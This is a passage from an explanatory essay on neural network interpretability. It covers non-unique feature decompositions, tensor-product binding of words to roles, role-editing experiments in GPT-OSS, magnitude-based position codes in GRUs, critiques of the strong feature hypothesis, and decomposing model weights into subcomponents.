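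Either list alone makes some circuits look more complicated than they are. If we describe activations by attributes, the elephant circuit has three inputs here and fifty in the full example. If we describe them by animals, the size circuit has four inputs here and a thousand in the full example. A sparse autoencoder would learn the animals, because it can rebuild the elephant from one element at strength √3 (about 1.73), while the attributes need three elements with a total strength of 3. The sparsity penalty favors the lower total and doesn't depend on the circuits.

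The elephant's neighbours depend on the list too. In the full space, the elephant is equally far from the other three animals. But it matches the llama in size, the goldfish in furriness and the squirrel in tameness, so a circuit that reads only one of these attributes groups it with whichever animal shares that attribute.

Critics of the example argue that the attributes are the real parts, since a network that stores an elephant only as a set of attributes can't represent an unusual elephant. They are right about the version with three attributes, where a small elephant would be at (−1, −1, −1) and the readings for elephant, squirrel and goldfish would all be 1/3. The problem shrinks as attributes are added. With fifty attributes, each 1 or −1, changing one lowers the elephant reading only from 1 to 0.96. Calling the attributes the real parts also ignores the network's circuits for a thousand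 particular combinations of them.

This example lacks only a unique list of parts. The activation separates into parts, and linear readings recover them, but this is equally true of two different lists. The example is hypothetical, so we can't use it to estimate how often trained networks work this way.

### Binding words to their roles

If a network represented a sentence by adding its vectors for "dog", "chases" and "cat", the sum would be the same whichever animal was doing the chasing. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys ways to avoid this. One is to represent an ordered pair (*x*, *y*) as *Ax* + *By*, where *A* and *B* are different fixed matrices, so that swapping *x* and *y* changes the result.

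Another is the tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987. It pairs each filler, such as a word, with a role, such as subject or object, and multiplies every coordinate of the filler by every coordinate of the role. Suppose "dog" is (2, 1), "cat" is (1, 3), the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). Then

"dog" as subject = (2, 2, 1, 1),

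"cat" as object = (1, −1, 3, −3).

If we leave out the verb, "dog chases cat" is the sum of these, (3, 1, 4, −2), while "cat chases dog" is (3, −1, 4, 2). In the first sentence, averaging the first two numbers and then the last two gives (2, 1), the subject "dog". Subtracting the second number in each pair from the first and halving the result gives (1, 3), the object "cat".

The cosine between two of these products equals the cosine between their fillers times the cosine between their roles. The two roles here are perpendicular, so "dog" as subject and "dog" as object have a cosine of 0. "Dog" and "cat" as subjects have a cosine of 0.71. A researcher who looked up the nearest neighbours of "dog" as subject would find "cat" as subject but not "dog" as object.

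A sparse autoencoder would probably also miss the connection between two directions that represent the same concept. Wattenberg and Viégas consider activations of the form *x* + *Ay*, where *x* and *y* draw on the same *m* concepts. They expect dictionary learning to find 2*m* directions, two for each concept, and call the duplicates echo features. For example, a model might have one direction for a toxic current word and another for a toxic previous word. A probe could detect toxicity well from the second direction even if the model's next word depended mostly on the first. Subtracting the probe's direction would then do little to change the output. Wattenberg and Viégas call this a plausible but speculative explanation of why the best vectors for prediction and for steering often differ.

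### Moving an adjective inside GPT-OSS

In August 2026, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, reported evidence that trained networks use products of this kind. They listed the fillers and roles in each input, then fitted a vector *f* for every filler and a vector *r* for every role, along with a matrix *W* and a constant vector *b*, so that

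*W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …) + *b*

came as close as possible to the network's activation. The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product. They then replaced the network's activations with the formula's output and checked whether the network could still do its task.

One of the networks was GPT-OSS-20b, a language model from OpenAI with publicly available weights. It did arithmetic, solved syllogisms, predicted the output of short Python programs and rewrote English sentences in three ways. The researchers replaced its activations for each problem at every layer. When they used roles designed for each task, such as "adjective describing the object", average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original on all six tasks. Giving every word the same role worked less well.

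To test whether the model relies on individual products, the researchers edited one part of the activations at a time. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the product for "polite" as an adjective describing the object and added the product for "polite" describing the subject. GPT-OSS then responded as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving adjectives this way worked 98% of the time when the task was to change a sentence's tense. Across all six tasks, the 31 kinds of edit worked 90% of the time on average.

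Most of these edits changed the activations of several tokens. When the researchers changed only the activation of the token they were editing, they could still replace one word with another nearly as well, but they succeeded much less often at moving a word to a new role. The model apparently spreads information about a word's role over the activations of other words, so one token's activation is not enough to find it.

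These edits would also work if the model had an unrelated vector for every pair, such as one for "polite" describing the subject and another for "polite" describing the object. The pairs would then be ordinary features on a very long list. To test this, McCoy and colleagues left some pairs out when fitting the formula, then tested it on inputs that contained them. In one experiment, the letter C never appeared in third place in the data used for fitting. If the pairs had unrelated vectors, the formula would match the *n* unfamiliar items to their places only by chance, once in *n*! attempts, or one in six for three items. It did much better than that for nearly every network and task, although not for arithmetic in GPT-OSS. This is strong evidence that the networks build the vectors for pairs systematically from fillers and roles.

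The evidence about which roles the networks use is weaker. The researchers chose the roles themselves and generated the inputs from templates. A formula with more detailed roles can imitate a simpler code. For example, one that counts positions from both ends of a list will fit a network that counts only from the left. The formula also covers the other main proposals for binding words to roles, so its success does not show that networks use the tensor product in particular.

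A code like this still separates into fillers and roles, but it isn't linear in them. The activation is a sum with one term for each filler-role pair, and no single direction has to represent "dog" in every role.

### Positions stored by magnitude

For most of the features described so far, a longer vector means the concept is more strongly present. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found small networks that use length to represent a symbol's position in a sequence. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols drawn from a set of 30.

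Suppose that the symbol *a* is (1, 0) and *b* is (0, 1), and that the network multiplies the first symbol by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence *b*, *a*, *a* becomes

(0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (0.11, 1).

The largest coordinate belongs to *b*, so the network outputs *b* and subtracts it, leaving (0.11, 0). It then outputs *a*, subtracts (0.1, 0) and outputs *a* again. The researchers call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. To change the second symbol to *b*, we add 0.1 × (*b* − *a*) to the original vector, which gives (0.01, 1.1). The network then outputs *b*, *b*, *a*.

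No direction represents "*a* in second place". Projecting onto (1, 0) gives 0.11, which mixes the second and third positions. As expected, probes could not decode the whole sequence at once from a 64-unit network, even when they were nonlinear, but probes that used each item they decoded to find the next one succeeded.

Csordás and colleagues tested three kinds of edit. The first two assumed a separate linear subspace for each position or for each pair of neighbouring symbols. The third added the scaled difference between two symbols, as in the example. The table shows how often each produced the intended sequence:

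| Units in the network | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Scaled difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

A weak search method probably doesn't explain why the search for subspaces failed in the small networks, because the same method succeeded on small networks that did not receive their own previous outputs. The last row covers the largest networks, which do have a separate subspace for each position. The scaled difference still worked on them 94% of the time, so a successful edit doesn't prove that a network uses the code on which the edit is based.

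In this case, only linearity fails. The sequence has a definite list of parts, and researchers can change one part without disturbing the rest. But they could not use cosine similarity to tell the positions apart, because *a* in second place and *a* in third place point in the same direction.

No one knows how common such codes are. An onion representation suits a network that recalls items in a fixed order, but it would work poorly if the network needed the fifth item first. The researchers suspect similar codes could occur in transformers, but they tested only GRUs on one simple task.

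### The strong feature hypothesis

Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, criticises a view that combines two assumptions. One is the strong linear representation hypothesis, that all or nearly all features are directions. The other is that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand without looking at the rest of the network. If both were true, a long enough list of directions would completely describe what a network computes, and researchers could check that the network was safe by going through the list.

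Smith, who was working on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, doubts that the world divides into simple concepts that such a list could contain. For example, it is unclear whether "greyhound" is a separate concept from "dog" or a variation on it. A network might also have variables that correspond to nothing in its input, like the counter in a computer program that repeats a step ten times. Researchers would learn little from collecting the texts that activate such a variable, because its meaning comes from its role in the computation.

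The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can know something tacitly. For example, a chess program might always move its knights correctly because of many small circuits, none of which represents the rule for knights. Smith also gives the example of AlphaZero, which may choose a move because it rated highest in a long search through possible continuations. The program stores its decision but may not store the reasons anywhere.

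Tacit knowledge can't be separated into parts, because no part of the activations represents the rule or the reason. AlphaZero shows that a whole system can have such knowledge, but it is weaker evidence about neural networks, since its search is ordinary code that runs outside the network. Smith later wrote that the essay should have been more confident and simply called the strong hypothesis wrong. The onion representations do contradict the claim that every feature is a direction, at least in small GRUs. They are not evidence of tacit knowledge, which would have to be tested in separate experiments.

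Another argument against the strong view is that features need not be computational primitives, the variables in the algorithm that a network runs. Researchers often define features as primitives, but in practice they accept anything that represents a noticeable property of the input and, when altered, changes the output in a sensible way.

The four animals could pass this test even if the network computed only with size, furriness and tameness. Each animal would then be a case, meaning a group of inputs that the network treats alike. A list of cases works well until an input belongs to none of them. A bear, which is large, furry and wild, would be at (1, 1, −1), and its readings for elephant, llama and squirrel would all be 1/3. We could predict how the network would treat a bear from the attributes, but not from the list of animals.

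Finding the primitives is hard even in tiny networks. Researchers studying a network trained on modular addition first described one layer as multiplying sines and cosines, and confirmed this by checking every possible input. Researchers later found that the layer approximates an integral, which explains how it computes those products.

### Useful without being exact

Defenders of feature lists can reply that a decomposition can be useful without being complete or unique. Smith accepts much of this. Someone looking for examples of worrying behaviour can learn a lot from the features researchers do find. The strong hypothesis is needed only to guarantee that nothing is missing from the list.

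The experiments on GPT-OSS and the GRUs support this reply. McCoy and colleagues predicted the results of most edits without knowing exactly how the model represents roles, and the scaled differences controlled GRUs that store positions differently. But these results cover only the kinds of input the researchers tested, and a wrong description is most likely to fail on unfamiliar ones.

An approximation can also be more regular than the activations it approximates. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct a sentence from the activation at its full stop. It reconstructed 71% of complex sentences exactly from the middle-layer activations of GPT-OSS, and 96% from the formula's approximations of those activations. The researchers conclude that language models follow the symbolic structure only roughly, while the formula follows it precisely. That interpretation is reasonable,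 but if it is right, someone who relied on the formula could miss errors caused by the network's departures from that structure.

### Looking for the parts in the weights

A more ambitious reply is to look for the parts in the network's weights instead of its activations. Dividing an activation into both animals and attributes counts everything twice. We can list both when we look at the weights, because the network has one set of weights that reads "elephant" and another that reads size.

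Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents:

*W* ≈ *U*₁*V*₁ᵀ + *U*₂*V*₂ᵀ + ….

Each subcomponent reads the activation along one direction, *V*, and writes the result along another, *U*. If one subcomponent reads "elephant" and another reads size, then *V*₁ = (1/3, −1/3, −1/3) and *U*₁ = (1, 0), and *V*₂ = (1, 0, 0) and *U*₂ = (0, 1).

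Many different sums give the same matrix, so the method looks for one in which the network can do without each subcomponent on most inputs. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the importance is 0, removing all or part of the subcomponent should leave the output unchanged. In the animal example, the weights that read "llama" give −1/3 for an elephant, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the network doesn't need those weights for an elephant, but it does need the ones that read size.

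The output must also stay the same whichever combination of unimportant subcomponents the researchers remove. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Both are important because removing only one would change the score, even though removing both would not. There are too many combinations to try, so the training procedure samples some at random and searches for others that change the output most. Further terms in the loss keep the number of important subcomponents low for each token and penalize subcomponents that are important too often.

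Earlier methods had the same aim. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a method that split all of a network's parameters into large components and kept the most influential ones for each example. That method's successor introduced the simpler subcomponents and learned to estimate their importance.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied their version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use after training, and an average of 205 were important for each token. With all the subcomponents in place, the model's prediction loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. When the researchers kept only those with an importance above zero, the loss rose to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training.

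The method balanced accuracy against the number of active parts better than transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a layer's output from its input. This clear lead disappeared when the researchers trained and tested both methods on the same objectives. They also report less feature splitting, and say they changed how the model predicts emotions by editing its weights by hand.

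The decomposition holds up less well when researchers search for harmful removals. After 20 search steps, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the altered and original predictions was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25.3, so removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents changed the predictions greatly. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but they don't claim that this decomposition is robust enough to establish what the network's parts are.

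Some problems with activations also occur in the weights. The researchers saw signs that some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activation pointed along *V* or against it. A note on the Transformer Circuits Thread points out that if two layers store features in superposition, the weights between those features must be in superposition too. Some of the connections are then by-products of overlapping directions, like the elephant circuit's reading of −1/3 for a llama. These connections are real, but it isn't obvious that they belong on a list of the network's mechanisms.

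Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, accept that a parameter decomposition is not unique without further constraints. They decompose the activations and weights together, and tie each part of the weights to the activation features it reads or writes. They demonstrate this on Qwen-3-8B, a much larger model than the one Bushnaq and colleagues used. The approach makes parameter decomposition more practical, but its list of weight components depends on a list of activation features, which may not be unique either.
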